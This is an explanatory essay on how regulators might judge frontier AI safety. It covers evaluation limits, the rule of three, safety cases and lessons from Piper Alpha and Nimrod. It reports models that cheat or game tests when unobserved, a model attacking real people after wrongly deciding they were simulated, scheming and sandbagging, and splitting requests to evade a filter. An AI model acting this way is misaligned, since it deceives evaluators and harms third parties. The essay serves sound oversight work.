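Models sometimes behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told the task was part of a test of its behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If Larch behaved the same way, a regulator who relied on the openly labelled test would underestimate its cheating by a factor of about five.

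Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has misunderstood what the evaluators want, for instance by mistaking a test of caution for one of persistence.

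A model's mistaken belief about a test can also harm people outside it. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the setting is simulated.

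Because the effect runs in different directions, a regulator cannot correct for it by lowering every test score by a fixed amount. Larch's maker would have to find out how Larch's behaviour depends on what it takes the situation to be. Evidence from outside staged tests helps with this, as road measurements did with Volkswagen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with auditors who actively look for failures. A rule that requires only the fixed tests would count Larch as compliant even if its maker did no monitoring or auditing.

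### What a clean test record can rule out

Suppose Larch behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Even then, *n* tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. Setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

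With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 failures per million uses. Larch's true failure rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. If the regulator wanted 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 in the formula would become 4.6.

The calculation treats the tests as independent. Suppose evaluators wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one thirty times. If the wording makes no difference to how Larch responds, they have effectively run 100 tests and the bound is about 3%, though the report would still list 3,000 tests.

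Tests can also be too narrow. If only a fraction *w* of real use resembles the tests, the bound on the overall failure rate becomes *w* × 3/*n* + (1 − *w*), because the tests give no information about the remaining uses and Larch could in principle fail at all of them. When 1 − *w* is much larger than *w* × 3/*n*, running more tests of the same kind hardly lowers the bound, as the table shows.

| Larch's record, with no failures | Failures per million uses that the record cannot rule out |
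|---|---|
| 3,000 independent tests, all resembling real use | 1,000 |
| 3,000 tests that are rewordings of 100 scenarios | About 30,000 |
| 3,000 independent tests, resembling 99% of real use | About 11,000 |
| 3 million independent tests, resembling 99% of real use | About 10,000 |

The last two rows assume the worst about the untested 1%. The company will usually have some reason, possibly a good one, to expect Larch to behave there much as it did in the tests. But that reason has to come from knowledge of the model and its uses, because the test record does not contain it.

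### Putting the assumptions in writing

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers who rely on evaluations to publicly list the assumptions behind them and justify each one, leaving out anything that might help an attacker. Outside experts would judge the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger, if the developer provided no list, or if the experts found the list inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think a company should still run evaluations whose assumptions it cannot defend, but should not use the results to argue that a model is safe.

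The proposal covers predictions about future models as well as tests of present ones. Suppose Larch's maker is training a more capable successor and plans to pause if it sees an early warning sign, such as the model completing the easier steps of a cyberattack. The plan works only if a model always acquires the easier skills before the dangerous ones, with enough training in between for the company to run a round of tests. If the company tests each time training computation doubles, and the dangerous skill appears only 50% more computation after the easier ones, it could miss the warning.

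Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to predict the size of that gap, or whether there will be one, since both skills might arise together from a common cause. They think evaluators may be able to track everything that makes models more capable, including computation, better data and better algorithms, if developers have to report honestly.

An argument that needs several assumptions to hold can be weak even if each one is reasonable. If a safety claim depends on three independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want the experts to find that the assumptions hold "with very high probability", but do not give a figure.

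The main objection is that few developers could pass. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify the assumptions needed to rule out harm by a model acting on its own. A regulator who applied their rule strictly would have to halt any project where that danger was serious, however carefully the company had worked. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, but a company could reasonably call it a moratorium on frontier development. A milder regulator might let Larch operate under restrictions that don't depend on the disputed assumption.

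A company could also treat the list of assumptions in *Declare and Justify* as another form to fill in, copying each one and writing a vague paragraph under it. Outside reviewers would have to be willing to send such a submission back.

Even so, a written assumption gives other people something to check. If regulators had required Volkswagen to state that its emission controls worked the same way on the road as in laboratory tests, and to give evidence, the company would have had to admit the difference or lie about a specific fact. An engineer who knew about the difference, or a researcher with a portable sensor, could have shown that the statement was false.

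### What procedures do well

Because Local Law 144 is procedural, the Comptroller could show that New York had missed so many potential breaches. Two people checking whether an employer has posted an audit summary on its website should agree, which is also why students could check 391 employers. If the law had required employers to understand their hiring tools, the department could have replied that its staff had judged the companies' explanations differently, and it would have been hard to show that the department was wrong.

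Procedures also limit what officials can do. An official who can reject a company's explanation as too thin can misuse that power to punish a company the government dislikes, or to favour one where he hopes to work. A reporting deadline is much harder to misuse in these ways. If Larch's maker must report a serious incident within five days, its smallest competitor must too, and a company that reports on the fourth day can prove that it complied. This matters particularly to new companies, which may understand their models well but employ no former officials to explain them persuasively.

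The records are valuable even when nobody reads them at first. If Larch causes an accident, investigators can compare its behaviour with the stored test results and see whether the company had any warning. They can do this only if the company had to keep the results before anyone knew they would matter.

Required steps can also prevent harm directly, if experts know which steps help. Some of the best evidence on this comes from surgery, and it is mixed.

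### One checklist, two results

The operating team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks whether the patient has had antibiotics, and counts sponges and needles. Team members also introduce themselves and mention any difficulties they expect.

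Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The hospitals were in eight cities, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%, and organisations around the world adopted the checklist. Britain and Canada made surgical checklists compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then compared outcomes at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted surgical checklists. Their study is the largest of the thirteen in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

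| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | About 109,000 and 106,000 operations |
| Deaths | From 1.5% to 0.8% | From 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | From 11.0% to 7.0% | From 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

The Ontario study was big enough to detect a large benefit. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals.

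Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain. Their death rate before the checklist was already less than half that of the eight hospitals Haynes and colleagues studied. Most of the fall in deaths in that study was at the four sites in lower-income countries, where the rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four sites in richer countries, it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. However, complications at those four sites also fell, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and there was no similar fall in Ontario.

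The eight-hospital study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so some of the hospitals might have been improving anyway, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching. The Ontario study had no comparison group either, and it relied on administrative records, which can miss complications that trained observers would notice.

The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff and researchers recorded what happened in the operating room. The share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and most reported figures close to 100%. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely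 reason for its result was that surgical teams had not really used the checklist. In Colorado, observers in operating rooms found that teams often complied poorly and that compliance varied by surgical specialty.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including one of 6,935 patients at an American hospital that trained and coached its surgical teams. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections overall barely changed and deaths did not fall. Researchers who compare many outcomes, as they did in this study, will sometimes find an improvement by chance.

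The checklist probably helps when it gets a team to talk and to check things it would otherwise have skipped, and does little when somebody ticks the boxes from habit. Ontario's compliance figures could not distinguish the two, because a hospital reports 100% in both cases, so somebody had to watch in the operating room. An official with a complete set of test reports for Larch has the same difficulty, and would learn more from rerunning a few of the tests than from confirming that no report is missing.

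## How safety cases work and why some have failed

An official with a complete set of test reports for Larch still has to decide what they prove. In a safety case, the developer must set out that reasoning in writing and defend it. Britain has required safety cases for decades for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Some of them were long and expensive but still wrong about the most important danger.

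### The parts of a safety case

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The top claim is the statement that the developer wants others to accept. Engineers divide it into sub-claims, and divide those further until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly. Each level includes an argument for why the lower claims, if true, make the upper one true. The context defines the terms and where the claim applies. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate one of the steps.

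Suppose Larch's maker wants to claim that Larch cannot materially help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. It first has to set the context. It might define a novice as someone who has never worked in computer security, and a serious attack as one that causes more than $10 million in damage. "Material help" could mean giving the novice a clearly better chance of success than a search engine and older software would. The company might also limit the claim to the next six months and to customers who use Larch through its own website.

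The simplest argument would be that Larch lacks the ability to help an attacker. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined an "inability" argument for cyberattacks and thought it might be adequate for the models of the time. That argument is much harder to make for a frontier model in late 2026, after such models have broken into real companies' systems. Larch's maker would probably have to concede that Larch could help an attacker and argue that its safeguards prevent it from doing so. Barrett and colleagues call this a control argument. A small version might look like this.

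| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** Larch, as sold on the company's website, cannot materially help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack | The four claims below |
| **Filter:** A filter blocks the help a novice would need | Fifty testers spent two weeks trying to get past the filter, and none obtained a working attack |
| **Monitoring:** If someone gets past the filter, staff close the account before the attack is ready | In a drill, staff caught all 20 simulated attackers within four hours |
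| **Security:** Nobody outside the company can run Larch without the filter | A security audit found no way to copy the model |
| **Side-claim:** A novice has no other way to get Larch's help | A review of every product that uses Larch |

The side-claim is easy to leave out. Without it, the other three could all be true and the top claim false, for instance if the company had also licensed an unfiltered Larch to a games studio. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer promises to take its model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. The developer supports this promise with time limits for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. The limits add up to seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends, so Barrett and colleagues make that condition a separate claim, which a reviewer can question.

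Other steps replace something hard to check with something easier to check. In the same example, the developer points out that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, and infers that an AI-assisted attack would not either. To support that inference, the developer needs a reason to expect AI-assisted attacks to resemble earlier ones. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their illustration is a strong argument, but it lets a reviewer see exactly where the weakness is.

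### Attacking one step

Suppose a reviewer notices that each of the fifty testers used a single account and asked for an attack more or less openly. A patient novice could instead split the work into dozens of small requests across several accounts, such as explaining an error message or tidying up some code, and then combine the answers.

This is an undercutting defeater, which leaves the test result intact but breaks the inference from that result to the claim that the filter works. A rebutting defeater would be direct evidence against the claim, such as a novice having already beaten the filter. An undermining defeater would be a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as half the testers' logs being missing.

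The company could rerun the test and tell the testers to split up their requests. If the testers still fail, the company has answered the doubt, and it should record both the doubt and the new result. If they succeed, the claim about the filter is false, and rewriting the argument will not make it true. The company would have to change the product, for instance by linking accounts that share a payment card and filtering their requests together, and then test it again. It could also narrow the context by offering Larch's programming features only to customers whose identity it has checked.

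The same doubt weakens the claim about monitoring. Staff in the drill were looking for an attack developing in one account, and they might notice nothing suspicious if it were split evenly across ten. An official with a checklist would have found that the company had completed both the test and the drill, and would have had no reason to compare them.

### How small doubts add up

A safety case with no known defeaters still leaves some doubt about every part. Barrett and colleagues tried to add up these doubts using two calculations from Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a method for building and challenging safety cases. They applied the calculations to a seven-part fragment of the cyberattack case, in which every part had to be true.

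One way to calculate confidence in a safety case is to multiply the probabilities that its parts hold. For seven independent parts to reach 95% together, each needs a probability of about 99.3%, the seventh root of 0.95. The other way is to add the doubts about each part. Splitting a total doubt of 5% equally among seven parts allows about 0.7% each, which again means about 99.3% confidence in every part. A case with a hundred parts would need roughly 99.95% confidence in each.

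Such a figure seems hard to justify for a claim like "a novice has no other way to get Larch's help". Developers can do better by supporting a claim with two separate arguments. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But if Larch's filter and its account monitoring depend on the same software to recognise an attack, one mistake could defeat both.

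Most people who work with safety cases distrust these numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little meaning to the final figure and recommend using it to compare arguments or find weak points. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the panel of experts who estimate the probabilities with language models. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't ensure they are correct.

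### Piper Alpha

Safety cases are older than the disaster that made them well known. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers began in the 1970s to require an explicit argument connecting a system's design and tests to its safety, and in the 1990s to organise that argument around claims and evidence.

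On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. A written permit system should have warned them, but people did not follow it reliably. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before, but Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, considered the inspection superficial.

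Cullen's report of 1990 made 106 recommendations. The best known led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, which required operators to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show how they controlled them. An operator could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. The operator therefore had to persuade the regulator, whereas previously an inspector who was uneasy about a platform had to find a rule that the operator had broken.

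An EU official who doubts the safety argument for Larch is closer to the inspector's position before 1992, because the official still has to find evidence.

The evidence that the offshore regime reduced accidents is weak. Reported oil and gas leaks on British installations have fallen since the 1990s, and no British platform has had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. But in the same period, Cullen's other recommendations took effect, responsibility for offshore safety moved to a different regulator, and companies fitted better equipment. No similar group of platforms stayed under the old rules for comparison.

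Disasters are also too rare for their absence to prove much. If the old regime would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average, the chance of none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would still be e^(−33/25), or about 27%.

The evidence is no better in other industries. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander, who work on safety cases themselves, observe in *Safety Cases* (2021) that supporters have defended the method with theories of argument and plausible common sense. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. Safety cases may well have prevented accidents offshore, but a regulator who adopts them for AI would be relying mainly on the reasoning behind them.

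### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but lost radio contact about five minutes after the first warning. The pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died.

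Fuel had escaped and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer who later became a judge, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) traced the danger to design changes from the 1960s onwards that put fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Fuel had leaked on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call", according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

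The Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft to its manufacturer, BAE Systems, which worked on it from 2001 to 2005 at a cost of about £400,000. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials accepted it as complete during a PowerPoint presentation. A regulator could reasonably have asked whether the people who signed the case understood it.

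About 40% of the hazards in the completed case were still open or inadequately controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment that contained fuel and hot pipes. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident.

He put much of the failure down to the people working on the safety case assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treating the case as paperwork. A long record without a catastrophe is some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence when the aircraft is ageing, leaks have already occurred and crews are using it more heavily. Larch's maker could make the same mistake if it gave Larch new tools and longer tasks but still relied on an earlier year of trouble-free use.

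### Audits of the process

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings in military safety cases generally. Many concerned the documents themselves, which were far too long, partly because consultants had to justify their invoices, and used language that few people could follow. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, the writers dug through decades of design records and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear. The finished documents sat on shelves or in databases that front-line staff could not easily use.

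Project teams also routinely hired consultants to prepare safety cases for aircraft they might never have seen. A mechanic at Kinloss would have known which couplings leaked, but the consultants had no obligation to ask. Haddon-Cave also found that the cases tended to reach the answer the customer wanted, because the people preparing them set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.

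The most serious shortcoming for a regulator was that auditors tended to check how a safety case was produced and not its substance. An auditor can confirm that a hazard is in the log, that an independent adviser attended the meetings and that the right person signed the report, all without asking what happens if fuel reaches a hot pipe. The safety case was supposed to replace box-ticking with reasoning, but an audit that doesn't examine the reasoning turns it back into a procedural requirement.

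The railways had the same problem, and an inquiry heard about it several years before XV230 caught fire. Lord Cullen led this inquiry too, after a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Holden thought some auditors lacked the skill to do more, while others believed their job was only to check compliance with an accepted case. Cullen also heard that hiring outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

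Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the equipment. Each aircraft type would have one short document, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single register of risks. He proposed calling it a "Risk Case" because its purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The safety engineers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who advised him, thought a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they were not.

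Haddon-Cave said in December 2009 that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The ministry also set up an independent regulator for military aviation. However, Feakins and colleagues say it reviewed and rejected the idea of a risk case.

Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases. He called them "invaluable" when used properly, because they give engineers a structure for anticipating and reducing risks. The Nimrod case was meant to find catastrophic hazards before they killed anyone, and he thought a competent team could have done so. His evidence shows that the Nimrod case failed because of careless work, but it cannot show how often a regulator should expect careful work.

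### Safety cases in nuclear power

The British nuclear industry has used safety cases for longer than any other industry, and it has an excellent safety record. Even so, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded in November 2025 that the industry's safety cases had lost their purpose. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended restoring them as documents for operators' own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

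Nimrod's safety case was careless, but Fingleton mostly criticised excessive caution. Operators had little financial reason to resist a regulator's demands and good reason to avoid delay, so they added detail that might prevent a challenge. The documents became longer, more technical and harder for the regulator to review. Both sides then hired consultants, who had no incentive to simplify. Fingleton warned that readers could no longer "see the wood for the trees", the same complaint Haddon-Cave had made about military safety cases.

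Fingleton's remedy is close to a standard of demonstrated understanding. He wanted operators to write safety cases "to demonstrate they understand the assets for which they are responsible". He also recommended that operators and regulators agree early to aim for simplicity, that staff closest to the hazards lead in removing needless steps, and that regulators challenge complexity as readily as omissions.

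One part of the recommendation is in tension with the lessons of Nimrod. For defence nuclear sites, Fingleton wanted the team responsible for the equipment to do most of the technical review. To reduce duplicated effort, people further from the work would focus more on whether the team had followed its processes, though they would still examine selected high-risk areas. But if the first team shared a false assumption, as the Nimrod team did, these reviewers would be unlikely to notice unless they chose to examine the area it affected.

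A regulator's technical judgement can matter a great deal. Peter Bishop, who has worked on the assurance of nuclear control systems for decades, agreed with some of the taskforce's interim criticisms. But in *Nuclear regulations in transition* (2025), he also recalled a design that was turned down because it let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one, a fault that only someone who understood the design could see.

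The UK government accepted Fingleton's recommendation. Its March response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), described existing safety cases as excessively detailed tools for regulatory compliance. Ministers want concise statements that operators own and understand, and do not want consultancies writing them "to tick boxes for regulators". The plan was for government, operators and regulators to agree on a direction by the end of summer 2026 and for operators to adopt the new practices fully by summer 2027. It is too early to know whether shorter cases will be better, since a company can write a short one either because it knows exactly which hazards matter or because it has not looked for them.

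### Leveson's objection

Haddon-Cave's remedies rely on better people and better documents to repair the method. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the trouble begins with the task itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her main objection is that making such an argument invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

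This can happen even if the engineers at Larch's maker are honest. If their manager asks them to show that the filter works, they will naturally test the attacks it was built to stop. They may read an ambiguous result as a success and stop testing once they have enough successes to fill the report. If the manager had asked them to get a novice past the filter, they might have thought on the first day to split the requests.

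The bias can affect the regulator too. An official who reads 300 pages of reasons why Larch is safe starts from the company's list of hazards and its way of dividing up the problem. Mistakes in the document are easier to notice than hazards it leaves out.

Some safety engineers think Leveson overstates the danger of confirmation bias. In a mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if it is such a large problem, the engineers who assess civil aircraft for the American authorities don't suffer badly from it. According to another message on the list, in the thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, with no sign of a systematic difference. This is fair evidence that other forms of certification could have the same weakness, but it does little to show that the weakness is small, since people seldom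 notice their own confirmation bias.

Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as that companies write them only after development ends, but consider confirmation bias a credible worry. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

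### Requiring a search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that anyone building a case in support of a system naturally risks confirmation bias. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires the developer to search systematically for defeaters, which are doubts about the case. The developer must record each one, and then either show that it is mistaken or change the system or the argument. Doubts that remain are also recorded, with a decision about whether they are acceptable. A reviewer can therefore see the developer's doubts as well as its conclusions.

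They also set a stricter test for evidence than whether it fits the claim, because the same result might be almost as likely if the claim were false. Let *a* be the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *b* the chance if it is false. One measure they recommend for the evidence's weight is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

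If Larch's filter works, the chance that all fifty testers fail might be 95%. If the filter can be beaten only by splitting requests, and none of the testers tried that, the chance might still be 80%. The weight is then (0.95 − 0.80)/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.09. If the testers had been told to split their requests, the chance that they all fail against a weak filter might drop to 10%, and the weight would rise to about 0.81. The report would contain the sentence "Fifty testers failed" in both cases. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these chances, but asking informally whether the testers would also have failed against a weak filter would still have exposed the weakness of the original test.

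Their own example is a machine that has "passed *N* tests". They point out that almost any machine will eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counts its failures. The claim has to be that it passed *N* tests in succession and failed none, because otherwise the evidence would fit an unreliable machine as well as a reliable one.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team tries to prove that the system is unsafe. This team has the easier job, since it needs only one strong defeater. A team asked to explain how a Nimrod might catch fire would have had good reason to start where fuel ran near hot pipes. The official safety case had to show that every hazard was under control, and the people writing it could overlook this one among the others.

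A determined company could still fill its record with weak doubts that are easy to answer and leave out the one that would delay the product. The record will also miss any doubt that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people from outside the developer join the search, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Assurance 2.0 also has little track record. At most two of the 19 practitioners in the interviews Barrett and colleagues cite named it as a way of gaining confidence in a safety case, and Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto offers no evidence that the approach has reduced accidents.

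Safety cases also depend on the regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists one published criticism that the method has no value without a suitable regulatory culture. If Larch's maker records an honest and serious defeater, the official who reads it must be willing to withhold approval. If officials usually approve such cases anyway, the company learns that disclosing serious doubts has no consequences. If they punish companies only for the doubts they disclose, the company learns to disclose fewer.

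### What AI safety cases have left out

Researchers began seriously adapting safety cases to frontier AI in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work kept the name and the diagrams but left out much of the older practice.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI researchers for starting safety cases too late. In the older industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly treated it as a justification that a developer writes when a finished model is ready for release. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Tests such as firing birds into the engine are only part of the argument for its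 safety. A developer that trains a model first and then looks for reasons to release it has missed the chance to remove some of the danger during development.

A safety case of the older kind would have begun before Larch was trained. The company would have asked which data might teach Larch to write attack software and whether it could leave those data out. It would have recorded why it chose its training method and what new hazards that choice might create. After release, it would have revised the case whenever customers found new uses for Larch. It would also have planned in advance how to withdraw the model.

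Feakins and colleagues also find that AI safety cases do not treat hazards systematically. Researchers have tended to start with a few catastrophes, such as a model that helps build a biological weapon or deceives its developers. Some define a catastrophe by a threshold, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal would then count as a hazard from the start or only once somebody can foresee enough deaths. The answer is unclear, and nobody has settled who decides. Older industries keep a hazard log, a running list of everything that could cause harm and what the company is doing about each item.

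Once engineers identify a hazard, they try to eliminate it. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or the harm it would do, and someone with authority accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. British law generally requires them to continue until the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues give an AI example in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used a training method to cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. In an older industry, a company would also have to record who accepted the remaining risk and why.

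Some AI safety cases lack the argument that is the point of the method. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case about cyberattacks because it cites evidence that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack but does not explain why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues broke the same claim down into smaller steps, which exposed several doubts that the original version had hidden.

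These criticisms are persuasive about the missing steps, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Aircraft engineers know a good deal about which design decisions make an engine safer, so a record of those decisions is strong evidence. AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a model safer, so a company could document every choice it made in training Larch without knowing what effect most of them had. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no equivalent of the detailed engineering standards that safety cases elsewhere rely on, and that many of the older quantitative methods may not transfer.

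Their own example links each of two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, to controls during development, at release and afterwards. It is a basic illustration and does not show that the controls would work. A company that followed it would have a more complete account of what it had done about each hazard. To judge whether that was enough, a reviewer would still have to examine the evidence for each control and look for doubts the company had missed.

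## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety arguments

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written down why they expected their models not to cause a catastrophe, and outside reviewers have judged whether the reasons were good. These reviews are the closest anyone has come to trying an understanding standard on frontier AI. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the reviewers had no power to hold back a model if they found its safety argument weak.

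### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims were.

DeepMind first claimed that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Its stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans, so that it could act without its overseers noticing. Situational awareness roughly means knowing that it is an AI system and what setting it is running in. DeepMind based this claim on published research and its own threat analysis. It then used evaluations on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

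If *H* is severe harm through scheming, *S* is stealth and *A* is situational awareness, the argument runs:

1. *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause *H*.

The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the first two lines. Lacking either ability is enough, so the conclusion could still hold if the argument were wrong about one of them. But the evidence on both abilities came from watching the model attempt tasks, and a model that deliberately did badly on tests (known as sandbagging) could seem to lack both.

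### Four person-months of review

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team otherwise relied on published documents. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield co-wrote, and set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

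The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming because its safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said society should decide which harms count. The reviewers thought that until society decides, the company has to state the scale of harm it means. For their own work, they counted as severe any single incident that caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

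The safety case also did not describe the system. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant only the neural network or also the tools, long-term memory and guardrails that people might attach to it. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", but this could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A model that summarises papers for one laboratory has far fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that edits software used by billions of people. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

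The reviewers had so little contact with the company that they spent much of their time supplying missing information, including their own analysis of how the model might cause harm. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. A regulator with the power to return an application could do the same, and would save most of the four months.

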